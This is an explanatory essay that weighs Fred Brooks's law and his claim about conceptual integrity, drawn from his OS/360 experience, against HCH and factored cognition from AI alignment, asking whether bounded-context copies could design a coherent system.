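# Brooks's Law, Conceptual Integrity and Whether HCH Can Design Coherent Systems

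## Two claims about software teams and a question about HCH

Fred Brooks (1931–2022) was an American computer scientist who managed the writing of the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. He later argued from that experience that adding people to a late software project makes it later, and that a coherent design has to come from one mind or very few. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised scheme from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. In HCH, a person answers a hard question with help from copies of themselves, each of whom can call on further copies. In some versions, no copy sees more than a small piece of the problem. If Brooks was right about design, it is hard to see which copy in those versions could design a large, coherent system.

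### Brooks and OS/360

Brooks joined IBM in 1956 and ran the System/360 project from its start in late 1961, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Frederick P. Brooks Jr*. At the time, almost every computer IBM sold had its own instruction set and operating system. System/360 was meant to give them all a single instruction set, so customers could move programs from a small machine to a large one with little or no change. The obituary of Brooks in Communications of the ACM puts the project's cost at more than five billion dollars. In 1964 he moved from the hardware to the operating system, OS/360, which was already behind schedule and fell further behind after he added programmers.

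Brooks left IBM in 1965 for the University of North Carolina, where he first studied why managing the software had been so different from managing the hardware. His answer became *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book of essays he published in 1975.

### What the two claims say

Brooks's law is "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." It predicts what happens to the finishing date when a manager adds people to a project that has already slipped. It does not imply that a big team is always slower than a small one, or that a manager who hires early will regret it. Brooks argued that newcomers need a ramp-up period, during which they learn the project and take up the time of whoever teaches them, and that communication overhead, the work of keeping one another informed, can grow until it cancels the benefit of dividing the task. He also called the law an outrageous oversimplification,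 so one late project that recovered after a round of hiring is not much evidence against him. The law should be judged by how often it holds and under what conditions.

Conceptual integrity is the property of a system whose parts all follow one consistent set of design ideas. In *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design*, the fourth chapter of the book, Brooks argued that it is the most important consideration in system design. He preferred a system that omits some useful features but reflects one set of ideas to one with many good but uncoordinated ideas, because he thought the coherent system would be easier to use.

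This is a judgement about what makes a system good. Brooks also claimed that a coherent design has to be the work of one person or a handful of "agreeing resonant minds", and this second claim is the one that matters for HCH. Someone could accept the judgement but reject the second claim, agreeing that incoherent systems are miserable to use but still thinking that a large committee with good written rules could produce a coherent one.

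Brooks called the person or very small group in this position the architect. The architect decides what the system does and how it appears to its users. Brooks defined the architecture as the complete and detailed specification of the user interface, which for a large system means everything in all the manuals a user would have to consult. Implementation is how the machine does what the manuals describe, and Brooks was happy to give that work to many people. He said that new concepts often come from an implementer or a user, but that someone has to control which of them go into the system.

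Brooks still held this view in an essay he wrote twenty years after the book. Anderson (2000), in *Foundations of Software Engineering*, a set of lecture slides on that essay, quotes him as "more convinced than ever" that conceptual integrity is central to product quality, and reports that he considered having a single architect the most important step towards it.

The two claims need different evidence, even though they share an author and a project and both seem to favour small teams. A project can finish on time with a muddled design, and a lone architect can produce a beautiful one two years late. Records of team sizes and finishing dates can test Brooks's law, but testing whether a design needs one mind requires examining the design itself.

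The two claims meet in a practical dilemma, because a manager with a deadline wants many people on the project, but a coherent design needs only a few designers. University of Warwick's *Conceptual Integrity* reproduces the passage in which Brooks calls this dilemma "a cruel one". Part of his solution was to separate architecture from implementation, so that a few people decide what the system should be and many people build it.

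### Factored cognition and HCH

HCH takes the division of labour much further, because it divides the thinking itself. The general idea, called factored cognition, is that hard thinking can be split into small tasks, each done by someone who sees only that task. The term comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation, whose *Progress update* (2018) describes the tasks as "mostly context-free" and says that the people supervising them need not know the big picture.

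Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. It starts with all the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. Now suppose that during those 15 minutes you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as able and motivated as you are and also has 15 minutes, but the copies run so fast that you see their answers immediately. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on down. With one layer of assistants, 101 people do about 25 hours of work on a single question. With two layers, 10,101 people do roughly 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person, though none of them works for longer than 15 minutes.

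HCH is this arrangement with no limit on the number of layers. Pace, in *Humans Consulting HCH*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, repeats the definition that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in a 2016 post of the same title. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if Hugh had the machine. To answer, then, it has to reproduce Hugh consulting the machine, and inside that consultation there is another Hugh with the same machine, and so on. As a formula:

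HCH(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q, given that Hugh can put any question to HCH.

The definition is recursive, but the recursion can end in practice because some questions are easy enough for a copy to answer without asking another copy. The copies form a tree, in which each node is a copy working on one question. The node at the top, called the root node, receives the original question and gives the final answer.

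Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates the tree with the multiplication 351 × 5019. One way to split the problem is for the root node to ask one copy for 300 × 5019 and another for 50 × 5019, and keep 1 × 5019 for itself. The first copy neither sees nor needs the number 351. It splits its own question between two further copies, which answer directly with 1,500,000 for 300 × 5000 and 5,700 for 300 × 19. The first copy adds these and passes only the sum, 1,505,700, back to the root. The root adds that to the second copy's 250,950 and its own 5,019, and answers 1,761,669.

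In the basic scheme, a copy answers one question and is finished. Christiano later described a variant he called "Strong HCH", which allows conversation. As Ought explains it, a node in this variant can send follow-up messages to a copy it has already consulted, and the copy replies in light of the earlier exchange. A node puzzled by an answer can ask what the copy had assumed.

### Why anyone proposed it

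HCH was an attempt to define precisely what an AI system should aim for when it answers a question too hard for people to check. Christiano offered it as his best exact specification of a person's "enlightened judgment", and added that it had plenty of problems. Nobody can build HCH itself, because it requires perfect imitation and unlimited copies, but people can train systems that approximate it.

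Roughly, people would answer hard questions by breaking them into small ones, and researchers would record what each person saw, asked and replied at every step. A machine-learning system would learn to imitate those steps and then replace the assistants. A person working with many fast imitations of a person could tackle harder questions than before, and the researchers would train the next system on the results. Christiano calls this programme Iterated Distillation and Amplification. Ought gives a practical reason for the small steps, which is that recording explicit actions in narrow contexts was the only concrete way it knew to turn deliberation into training data.

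HCH is attractive because it would reach its answers by steps a person would take and endorse, however long the chain became. Ought's 2022 tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, makes the same argument for language models and contrasts supervising each reasoning step with training a system only on whether its final results look right. This does not guarantee good answers. Christiano did not know whether a tree of short efforts would match one person thinking for a long time. He also saw a tension between the system's power and its closeness to human judgement, since a more guarded Hugh makes the system less capable. In 2025 and 2026, HCH is best understood as an idealised reference point for thinking about how people might supervise capable AI systems, not as a design for a working product.

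### How much a node may see

Each of Ought's workers has 15 minutes and can see only a fixed maximum amount of a problem at any moment. These fixed limits on how much one node may read and how long it may work form a bounded context. They serve the training programme, because if a worker spent a month on a question, much of what led to the answer would build up in the worker's head, where no record could capture it.

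Only some versions of HCH have bounded context. Christiano's definition does not mention a time or page limit. In an earlier account of much the same idea, which he called "considered judgment", he imagined a person spending a few days on the question with an oracle and all the usual tools, including programming and experiments. Ought describes HCH as the limiting case with unlimited calls to the human worker, but still gives each worker only 15 minutes.

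This difference matters a great deal for design. A node with a day and a library could read the specification of a modest system from beginning to end, notice that two chapters contradict each other, and decide which to change. It could be the architect of a system that size, so coherence would not be a puzzle. A node with a few minutes and a page of text could not read the specification at all. Even the node with a day and a library could not be the architect of some larger systems. The manager of architecture for OS/360 wanted ten people and ten months just to write the external specifications, which is far more work than one person could do in a day, even with a library. Success or failure under one set of limits therefore does not settle what happens under another.

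### The question

Multiplication suits HCH unusually well because the rules of arithmetic determine how to split the problem and guarantee that the partial answers combine correctly, but design has no such rules. Suppose the original question is to design a calendar program, and the root asks one copy to work out repeating events and another to work out reminders. The first copy treats a weekly meeting as one entry with a rule for repeating it. The second assumes that every meeting is a separate entry with its own reminder. Both designs are sensible, but together they leave it unclear what happens to the reminders when someone cancels one week's meeting. The root will catch the problem only if both answers include their assumptions and it has time to compare them. Ought raises this worry about large trees in general: every worker may act sensibly on what they can see, and the whole can still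 fail unnoticed because no one sees all of it.

Brooks's remedy for that was to put someone in charge of the concepts. In HCH the obvious candidate is the root node, which makes the first split and gives the final answer. If it makes a serious mistake, the whole answer is wrong. But Brooks's architect knew the system as well as having authority over it, and a root with a bounded context may have only the authority. If coherent design needs one mind that holds the whole system, and no node can hold it, then either HCH fails at such design or something else can do the architect's work.

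Brooks's law applies less strongly to HCH. In the thought experiment, answers come back instantly, so adding copies cannot cause delays the way adding programmers did on OS/360. Some communication overhead remains, because a node has to spend part of its few minutes writing questions and reading replies.

Whether a node can hold the whole design depends on what "holding the whole" means. If the architect must know everything in the manuals, a node with a page of text cannot do this. Brooks estimated that the external description of a programming system was ten to twenty times as long as that of the computer it runs on. If the architect only needs to hold the ideas from which the manuals follow, and to recognise a proposal that does not fit them, much less text might be enough. A node might also be able to direct work on a large object without reading it, because many versions of HCH provide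 pointers, short references that let a node pass on the object or ask about it.

Brooks allowed for a few minds to design a system instead of one, so long as they agreed. Every node in HCH is a copy of the same person, with the same tastes and habits of judgement, so the nodes might be expected to agree. The copy that designed the reminders had no disagreement with the copy that designed the repeating events, but it didn't know what that copy had decided.

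## What Brooks concluded from running OS/360

Brooks's case for both claims rests mainly on his experience managing OS/360. In the preface to *The Mythical Man-Month* he called the book "essentially a personal view". He wrote it partly to answer Tom Watson, the head of IBM, who had asked why programming was so hard to manage. OS/360 was late, took more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate and did not perform well until several releases after the first. Brooks was proud of parts of it, but he dated most of its flaws to 1964 and 1965, when he was in charge, and took the blame for them.

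Brooks compared his conclusions with those of managers of very large programming projects at MIT, Bell Telephone Laboratories and elsewhere. But his argument about design relies most on OS/360, and on one decision in particular.

### Ten architects or 150 implementers

In *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design*, Brooks recalls meeting two of his managers one night to decide who would write the external specifications of OS/360, which would describe everything its users would see. The manager of architecture had ten good people and said they could do the job properly in ten months, but the schedule allowed seven. The other manager was responsible for implementing the control program, which manages the machine and runs other programs. He said his 150 people could write practical specifications on time, with the architects coordinating. He added that if the architects did the writing, his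 people would have nothing to do for ten months.

That argument had some force, since leaving 150 people idle for ten months would waste 125 person-years of paid work. The architecture manager replied that the 150 would also finish three months late, and that their specifications would be much worse. Brooks gave them the job anyway, and both predictions came true. He estimated that the lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging and made the system far more costly to build and change.

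If the architecture manager was also right about his own team, both plans would have delivered on the same date, and the extra 140 people saved no time. This is evidence about conceptual integrity more than about Brooks's law, because Brooks was choosing who should start a task, not adding people to a late one.

The plan that failed also had a small group of architects in a coordinating role, though Brooks does not describe how much coordinating they did. The plan he regretted was rather similar, on paper, to having the root of an HCH tree design a system by coordinating many copies that each write a part.

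Elsewhere in the book he gives an example of parts of OS/360 that did not fit together. Programs were often too large for the available memory, so programmers planned "overlays", sections of a program that took turns occupying the same space. The OS/360 tool for joining pieces of a program had one of the finest overlay facilities anyone had built. But it relied on programmers planning overlays in advance, which conflicted with the rest of the system because that was now designed to allocate memory while programs were running.

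### From ease of use to one mind

Brooks argued for conceptual integrity on the grounds that it makes a system easier to use. The builders of OS/360 admired it for how much it could do, while the builders of a time-sharing system for a rival computer, the PDP-10, admired theirs for its simplicity. Brooks thought each group had half of the right goal. What matters to a user is how much the system does relative to how many concepts they must learn. Every added function takes the user time to learn, remember and look up in the manuals. This takes less time if all the parts follow the same conventions and reflect the same trade-offs. For example, a user who has learned that one command takes a file's name first and its destination second will expect the next command to do the same.

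He then said that conceptual integrity "dictates" a design from one mind or a few agreeing minds. The chapter doesn't support that step well enough. His best support comes two chapters later, in his account of the manual for the System/360 hardware. About ten people contributed the ideas, but only two, Gerry Blaauw and Andris Padegs, wrote the text. Writing a precise definition requires many small decisions that are not worth a meeting. One was how each operation should set the machine's condition code, a short record of how the operation turned out. No single decision matters much, but users suffer if different writers make them on different principles.

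This is a harder problem for HCH than a shortage of big ideas would be. A root node could write a page of principles and send it to every copy, but the copies would still make most of the small decisions. Since they are copies of one person, they might make many of these decisions the same way, which Brooks could not expect of 150 programmers.

Brooks's favourite example of coherence, Reims cathedral, suggests that the one mind behind a design need not be present throughout the work. Jean d'Orbais conceived the general plan, and eight generations of builders kept to it, each giving up some ideas of their own. A plan can apparently keep a large project coherent long after its author has gone, if the people who come later can tell what it requires and are willing to follow it.

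In a 2007 talk at a programming conference, Brooks extended the claim to art and engineering in general. Most great works, he said, came from one mind, and the exceptions came from two. One of his examples was Brunelleschi's dome on Florence Cathedral. Gabriel (2008), in *Designed as Designer*, replied that integrity also comes from hidden co-authors and from the thing being designed. Ezra Pound directed T. S. Eliot in cutting *The Waste Land* from about 1,000 lines to 434. The Florentines had already chosen a model by Neri di Fioravanti, and their master builders had sworn to follow it, before Brunelleschi worked out how to build the dome.

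Gabriel is right that crediting a work to one mind often leaves people out. But his examples are weak evidence that people who each see only a part can produce a design, because Pound had the whole draft in front of him and the builders in Florence had a model of the dome.

### How many people can work while few design

The first of Brooks's two remedies was to separate architecture from implementation. He illustrated the distinction with Blaauw's example of a clock, whose architecture is its face, hands and winding knob. A child who has learned to read a wristwatch can also read a church tower clock, even though the mechanisms inside can differ completely. Similarly, IBM built about nine models of System/360 with different internal designs but the same architecture.

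The split lets many people work because the implementers have real problems of their own. They can start designing algorithms, tables and module boundaries before the specification is finished, as long as they have a rough idea of what the system should do and firm limits on space and running time. Meanwhile others can work on basic techniques, such as sorting and searching, that the system will need regardless of the final specification. Brooks therefore thought that the 150 people would have had plenty to do while the architects wrote. He also said that coherent systems are faster to build and test, though his only evidence was experience.

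Keeping the architects' decisions intact took considerable effort. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks asks how ten architects can maintain the integrity of a system that 1,000 people are building, and answers with the methods his team used on the System/360 hardware. The architects met representatives of the implementers for half a day every week, and the chief architect decided whenever they could not agree. A yearly session, typically two weeks long, settled about 200 remaining complaints. Even with a very careful manual, people kept needing to ask what it meant, so an implementer who found it unclear between meetings was supposed to telephone the responsible architect instead of guessing. Each architect logged the questions and answers, and everyone received the combined logs weekly.

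The second remedy was the surgical team, an idea from the software engineer Harlan Mills. Brooks wanted the benefits of a small, expert team, but he calculated that such a team would be too slow for OS/360, which took about 5,000 person-years. Even if ten people were each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and gained another factor of seven because a small team needs less communication, they would need 5,000 / (10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years. By then the product might be obsolete.

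Mills proposed to split a large job among teams in which only one person does the "cutting". This surgeon specifies, designs, writes, tests and documents the team's program. A copilot knows all the code and argues over the design, but the surgeon can ignore the advice. Brooks filled out the team with eight more people:

- an administrator and an editor, each with a secretary
- a clerk who keeps the records and versions of the program
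- a toolsmith who builds and maintains the surgeon's software tools
- a tester
- a "language lawyer", who knows the obscure features of the programming language

When two equal programmers share a job, they normally divide it and then have to negotiate wherever their parts meet. In Brooks's surgical team, the surgeon and the copilot both know the whole program, and the surgeon decides when they disagree. Ten people contribute, but the design comes from only one or two of them.

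This division of labour is very different from factored cognition. The surgeon's helpers take over nearly everything except the central thinking so that one person can keep the whole program in mind, whereas HCH depends on delegating the thinking itself.

For a project of 200 people, Brooks imagined 20 surgical teams, so that only the 20 surgeons would have to coordinate. He thought that to produce a coherent system, they would still need a system architect to design the whole from the top down, and that the architect could manage this only by staying out of implementation entirely. The evidence he cited for the surgical team was one small trial, which had gone extremely well.

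### The charge of aristocracy

Brooks knew that implementers might resent this. A few architects would seem to get all the creative work while everyone else followed orders, and the product might lose the implementers' good ideas.

Brooks answered the charge of aristocracy with "yes and no". He argued that there must be few architects and that someone must control the concepts, which he called "an aristocracy that needs no apology". A good idea that does not fit the system's basic concepts should stay out. If many important ideas do not fit, the designers should scrap the design and start again from different concepts, because adding the ideas one at a time would leave the system with no consistent concepts.

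But Brooks thought that designing an implementation took as much invention as designing an architecture. The architect mostly determines how easy a system is to use, and the implementers mostly determine how much performance it gives for its cost. He even thought a fixed architecture helped implementers, because without one a group spends most of its energy arguing about what to build. He quoted R. W. Conway, whose group at Cornell wrote a compiler for PL/I and decided not to change the language, because debates about improving it would have taken all their effort.

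Brooks's defence of architects' authority assumes that they hear about the problems their decisions cause. He expected builders to object when a minor feature turned out to be expensive to build, and said they were often right. An architect who could not take in those objections would lack the knowledge needed to make that authority useful.

### Authority is a tree and communication is a network

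In the seventh chapter Brooks asks why large projects fail to coordinate, using the Tower of Babel as his example. He distinguishes the structure of authority from the structure of communication. If every worker has one boss, the lines of authority form a tree. But a decision in one part of a project can affect people anywhere else in it, so the lines of communication form a network. Brooks thought a tree was a "barely passable approximation" to this network. Organisations compensate with committees, task forces and other groups that cut across the lines of authority.

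One of his examples again involves overlays. A programmer has trouble with the overlay function and makes it slower, relying on statistics that show programs will rarely use it. Meanwhile, a colleague is designing a major part of the supervisor, the program in overall control, to depend critically on the speed of that function. Neither is careless, but the loss of speed changes the specification of the whole system, so somebody has to announce it and consider what else it affects. Brooks recommended telephone calls, regular project meetings and a shared workbook so that people would find out about such changes.

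The copies in HCH have none of these. In the basic scheme, a node communicates only with the nodes directly above and below it, so communication follows the same tree as authority. Suppose one copy is working on overlays and another on the supervisor, each three levels below the root on separate branches. For the second copy to learn of the loss of speed, the first would have to mention it in its answer, and the two nodes above would have to keep that detail when they condensed their own answers. The root would then have to realise that it mattered to the other branch and send it down through two more nodes. Each of these nodes has limited time and good reason to leave out something that looks minor.

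By then the copy working on the supervisor may have finished, in which case someone has to ask the question again with the new information. Strong HCH would let a node return to a copy it had already consulted, but it would not let the two branches communicate directly.

Brooks saw organisation as a way to reduce the need for communication. If a manager divides the work well, people working on different parts have less to tell each other. This matters because the number of pairs who might need to talk grows much faster than the number of people. Brooks and David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon, disagreed about how far to reduce communication.

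### The dispute over information hiding

On OS/360, Brooks's team decided that every programmer should see everything, so each had a copy of the project workbook. It held all the project's documents, from objectives to internal specifications and memos. Within six months the workbook was about five feet thick. Changes averaged about 150 pages a day, and the programmers had to file them by hand. At two minutes a page, reading them would have taken five hours a day. The project moved to microfiche, which saved a million dollars. Brooks saw two drawbacks. Readers could not easily annotate microfiche, and updating it was too easy, because filing paper pages had ensured that people read the changes.

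Parnas thought programmers worked best when they were shielded from the details of everyone else's parts. Under his approach, called information hiding, each part, or module, hides its internal decisions behind an interface. In 1975 Brooks accepted that precise interfaces were good design, but he thought that depending on perfect ones was "a recipe for disaster". If an interface was wrong or incomplete, programmers who saw only their own parts might never find out.

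In the calendar program from the previous section, one copy treated a weekly meeting as a single entry and the other as many. With information hiding, the module for repeating events would keep its storage method private and offer a few operations, such as listing the meetings between two dates or cancelling one of them. The reminders module would use those operations and work equally well with either storage method. Its author would never have to read the repeating-events module, and the author of the repeating-events module could later change the storage without telling anyone.

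Brooks (1995), in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, conceded the dispute over information hiding under a heading that began "Parnas Was Right, and I Was Wrong". He now considered information hiding the only way to raise the level of software design. He still thought it could cause bugs, because programmers who can't look behind an interface may not know in detail what it means. But hidden modules withstand change better, and by then that mattered more to him.

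This change of view makes it much more plausible that implementers can work with a bounded context. In 1975 Brooks would have objected that a copy working on reminders needed to see the rest of the calendar program. In 1995 he would have said that the copy was better off not seeing most of the program, so long as it had a good description of the operations it could use. A node with 15 minutes could not read the OS/360 workbook, which eventually passed 10,000 pages, but it might well be able to read the interface of one small module.

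The concession does not settle how much the architect needs to know, because somebody has to write the interfaces. In the calendar program, someone must decide that a user can cancel a single meeting in a series, and that a reminder belongs to one meeting and not to the whole series. That person needs to know something about both modules, although not how either stores its data. This is easy with two modules, but in a system with thousands, the architect may still have to know a little about a great many of them, even though Parnas's method reduces what the architect needs to know about each.

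In 1975 Brooks wrote that a technical director could not delegate the architect's work without compromising the design's integrity. In his 1995 essay, *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years*, he accepted that one mind cannot do all the architecture of a very large product. He said a master architect should split the system where the interfaces between the parts are smallest and easiest to define. Each part then gets its own architect, who reports to the master architect, and the process can repeat within each part.

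This arrangement closely resembles an HCH tree, in which a root could split the system, give each part to a copy, and let the copies split their parts again. But the master architect must find where the system divides cleanly, and Brooks did not say how much of the system a person has to understand to do that. He also set no time limit, and presumably expected the architect to stay for the whole project and revise the boundaries when they turned out to be wrong.

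### How far to trust the account

There is little reason to doubt Brooks's basic account of the specification, since he was there and blames himself for the decision. It shows that a large group of professionals under schedule pressure can write late and incoherent specifications, even when the plan assigns a small team of architects to coordinate the group.

The episode does not establish that the ten architects would have done better. Their manager correctly forecast how the 150 implementers would do, but nobody tested his forecast about his own team. The extra year of debugging is Brooks's own estimate, and he did not explain how he reached it. He left IBM in 1965 and his successor ran the project until 1968, so he was probably not there for much of the debugging.

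Brooks had a second explanation for OS/360's flaws. He argued that designers tend to overload their second system with all the ideas they held back from the first, and OS/360 was the second system for most of its designers. He blamed the obsolete overlay facility on this tendency, but a small team of architects could have made the same mistake on their second system. We can't tell from his account how much of the trouble came from having too many designers and how much came from their working on a second system.

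His successful cases are not controlled comparisons either. He credited the separation of architecture from implementation with great success on System/360 and on Stretch, an earlier IBM computer. Yet he also described Stretch as an outlet for the "pent-up inventive desires of many people", and quoted a reviewer who found it ingenious but crude and wasteful. The System/360 architects had two advantages he called almost unprecedented: enough time to work carefully and as much political power as the implementers. Because IBM was building several models at once, it was also often cheaper to fix a machine that departed from the manual than to change the manual, whereas most projects changed the manual. A small group of architects might have achieved much less without those conditions.

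As Brooks warned in the preface to the 1995 edition, the opinions he added there draw on less experience than the original ones, because he had spent the intervening years on small projects at a university. He had seen student teams as small as four benefit from having a separate architect, but such a team is very different from a project the size of OS/360 with a master architect and several levels of sub-architects. He was also struck by how few of his 1975 claims anyone had proved or disproved in twenty years, so he reprinted them as a list, without the supporting arguments, hoping others would test them.

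## Models of what happens when people are added

Brooks's law rests on an argument as well as on what happened to OS/360. Whether newcomers help a late project depends on how much of their colleagues' time they take up and how much time the project has left. Anyone who guesses these two quantities can calculate when adding people should delay a project. Brooks did this for a small invented project in 1975, and others later built more elaborate models.

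### The three costs

In the second chapter of *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks criticized the man-month, the unit that managers used to estimate the size of a job. Twelve people for one month cost as much as three people for four months, but they get as much done only if they can divide the work completely and don't need to communicate. Cotton pickers can work this way, but Brooks thought programmers could not, even approximately, because new people need time to learn the project, communication takes time, and some steps have to follow others.

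In Brooks's account, each newcomer has to learn the technology, the project's goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work, and he assumed that this ramp-up effort grows in proportion to the number of people who need training. The Shape of Code blog post *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks’ law* (2014) treats ramp-up as an investment in which the existing staff give up some work now in return for the newcomers' work later. The project benefits only if it lasts long enough.

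Communication overhead continues for as long as the newcomer stays. Brooks estimated it by counting the pairs of people who could talk to each other. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each person can talk to n − 1 others and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. That gives 10 pairs for a team of 5, 45 for a team of 10 and 1,225 for a team of 50. Growing from 5 people to 50 therefore multiplies the number of pairs by more than 120.

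The formula gives the maximum number of two-person channels in a team. It doesn't measure how much people talk, and many pairs may never need to. An HCH tree of 50 nodes, for example, has only 49 links. Brooks applied the formula to work in which people must coordinate each part separately with every other part. He added that the problem gets worse when three or four people must confer at once, which the formula doesn't count.

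People in a large team can often work with far fewer colleagues than the team contains. Suppose that keeping up with one colleague takes 2% of a person's working time, or 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. If everyone in a team of 50 has to keep up with everyone else, each person spends 98% of the week on it, and the team gets as much done as one person working alone. If each person only has to keep up with four others, the team does the work of 46 people. The 2% is invented, but the comparison explains why Brooks and Parnas cared so much about how to divide a system.

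Extra people also can't speed up steps that have to wait for one another. Brooks compared this to bearing a child, which takes nine months no matter how many women a manager assigns to it. In software, he thought the problem was worst in debugging and testing. His rule of thumb was to schedule a third of a project for planning, a sixth for coding and half for testing. On that schedule, even if extra programmers made coding instantaneous, the project would be only a sixth shorter.

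### Brooks's late project

Brooks imagined a task that a manager estimates at twelve man-months and gives to three people for four months, with a milestone due at the end of each month. The team takes two months to reach the first milestone instead of one. If the estimate was wrong only for that first part, nine man-months of work remain. Finishing in the two months before the deadline would take four and a half people, so the manager adds two to the original three.

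Brooks supposed that one of the experienced people spends a month training the two new people. During that month only two people work on the task, and three person-months go into training that nobody had planned for. At the end of month three, seven person-months of work remain and the five people have one month left, so they miss the deadline. To meet it, the manager would have had to add four people instead of two, even if training were the only extra work.

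Brooks went further and concluded that the product is "just as late as if no one had been added", but the training month alone doesn't make it that late. The original three people would have needed three more months for the remaining nine person-months, finishing at the end of month five, a month late. After the training month, the enlarged team needs 1.4 months for its remaining seven person-months, so it finishes 0.4 months late. The project uses 18 person-months instead of 15 and finishes about two and a half weeks sooner.

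The newcomers don't help because repartitioning the task adds work, which Brooks described but did not quantify. The manager had divided the task among three people and now has to divide it among five, which wastes some finished work and lengthens system testing. Brooks said only that "substantially more" than seven person-months of work would remain after month three. For five people to finish no earlier than the end of month five, at least ten would have to remain. Repartitioning would therefore have to add at least three person-months, a quarter of the original estimate for the whole task, and more than three to make the project later.

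That could easily happen with a tangled program, but it seems much less likely with one made of well-separated modules. Brooks's example therefore depends more on how cleanly the work divides than on how quickly people learn.

Brooks advised setting a new schedule generous enough that it would not have to change again, or cutting the task formally. Otherwise, he thought, the team would cut it silently through hasty design and incomplete testing. He also worried that, after the first round of hiring, the project would still have missed its milestones at the end of month three and the manager would be tempted to add even more people.

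### Simulating a late project

The example also shows when adding people should backfire. If repartitioning the work takes no effort, the enlarged team takes a month and a half from the newcomers' arrival to catch up with where the original three would have been. The original three had three months of work left, so the larger team had time to catch up. If they had been within a month and a half of finishing, adding the two newcomers would have delayed them.

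Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Madnick studied this kind of trade-off with system dynamics, a method of simulating how quantities such as staff and remaining work affect one another over time. *The dynamics of software project staffing* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) used this method to simulate how managers had staffed an actual project. *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimiliation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) also used it to vary how quickly people leave a project, join it and settle in, and found that these rates can raise both the project's cost and its duration.

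Abdel-Hamid and Madnick tested Brooks's law in a 1991 book, *Software Project Dynamics*, which Brooks described in *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years*. They simulated a medium-sized application project, accounting for newcomers' learning curve and the extra training and communication, and varied how many people the manager added and when. Adding people to a late project always made it more costly, but did not always make it finish later. Newcomers always set the project back at first, and it took weeks to recover, so adding them early was much safer than adding them late.

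Stutzke built a simpler model and reached a similar result. According to Brooks, he analyzed in detail the effort of absorbing new people, including the time their mentors lose from the project. He then compared the model with a real project whose managers doubled the staff after a mid-project slip and still met the original date. This success shows that Brooks's law has exceptions, though one case cannot show how often doubling works. Stutzke also advised managers to choose late additions who would work within the existing process and not try to improve it.

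A third group, Hsia, Hsu and Kung, put more emphasis on the order of the work. The encyclopedia article *Brooks's law* quotes their 1999 conclusion that adding people to a late project always raises its cost but delays it only when enough of its tasks must be done in sequence. Otherwise, the project may be able to add people without further delay, provided it is not already at its maximum staffing.

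Brooks welcomed both the 1991 book, which he called the best treatment of his law, and Stutzke's work. But he pointed out that neither model included repartitioning, which he had often found to be far from trivial. This is a serious omission, because his own example works only if repartitioning takes a lot of work. Stutzke also left out the extra communication in a larger team, which he considered a second-order effect, but this omission, like the first, makes adding people look better than it is. Brooks could not tell how Abdel-Hamid and Madnick had handled communication.

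Brooks still stood by the law as "the best zeroth-order approximation to the truth", meaning a crude but useful guess before any corrections. He wanted it to stop managers from hiring blindly whenever a project slipped. That is a reasonable defence of a rule of thumb, but it means dropping the claim that added people always cause delay. How good the rule is depends on how often real projects have enough time left and cleanly divided work, and a simulation cannot measure that.

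### McConnell and Meyer object

Steve McConnell, a writer on software engineering, had often repeated Brooks's law before he changed his mind. In *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999), he argued that the law can apply only in the final phases of a project, and that most managers do not know when they have reached them. People on a typical project believe it is 90% complete for the last half of its life. If the manager thinks three weeks of work remain when there are really six months left, newcomers have plenty of time to become useful.

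He gave the example of a project with a twelve-month schedule. In month nine the developers say they are 75% done and that it is too late to add anyone. In month eleven they admit they will miss the date, so the manager adds two people and promises the product for month fourteen. The team releases it in month sixteen, with much less in it than planned, and the developers blame the manager for ignoring Brooks's law. But the month-fourteen date was a guess, so nobody knows whether the new people delayed the project or helped it. That is a good reason to distrust anecdotes about late hiring, including those in which it seemed to work.

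Brooks's example offers some support for McConnell. Brooks also considered the possibility that the manager had underestimated the whole task by half, in which case 18 person-months remain after month two and meeting the deadline would take six more people. He left the calculation as an exercise, but had no doubt that hiring would produce a poorer product, later, than keeping the original three. The original three would finish at the end of month eight. If they hired six people and all three spent a month training them, the team of nine could still do the remaining 18 person-months by the end of month five. Hiring would save no time only if the nine lost 60% of their time from month four to month eight to repartitioning, extra testing and communication. On these numbers, new people help more when the original estimate was further off.

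McConnell also called Brooks's month of training "absurdly conservative", because three people could hardly have done enough in two months to take a month to explain. Brooks could reply that newcomers have to learn the technology and the plan as well as the existing code. The disagreement matters little to the example, because the newcomers save time even with the full month of training, unless repartitioning takes a lot of work.

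The bigger problem for McConnell is that his claim that the circumstances in which hiring backfires are "easily identified and avoided" conflicts with his main argument, which is that most managers can't tell whether a project is 25% or 75% complete. Some of them will follow his advice and add people to a project that really is almost finished. A report he cites partly answers this objection, because the average business system in it overran its schedule by 120%, which suggests that managers are usually too optimistic. He also accepted that after some point in every project, adding people does harm, so he and Brooks disagree mainly about how late that point comes.

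Bertrand Meyer, an emeritus professor of software engineering at ETH Zurich, was more dismissive. In Communications of the ACM, he called the law an unwarranted generalisation from extreme cases. Thirty programmers can't do in a day what one does in a month, but he didn't think this meant that adding people usually fails. In ordinary cases, he thought the law was true only of bad management. A competent manager who adds people also sets up ways for the team to communicate and collaborate. Meyer wrote that anyone with industry experience had seen good managers rescue failing projects partly by adding people.

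Meyer is right that the outcome depends on what else the manager changes. But he nearly defines a good manager as "the one to whom Brooks' Law does not apply", and under that definition no failure could count against his claim. He also doesn't estimate how many managers qualify, and if few do, the law is still good advice for the rest. His comparison with a comedy sketch about a maid service that sends a crowd of cleaners doesn't help his argument much, because housework is far easier to divide than a program.

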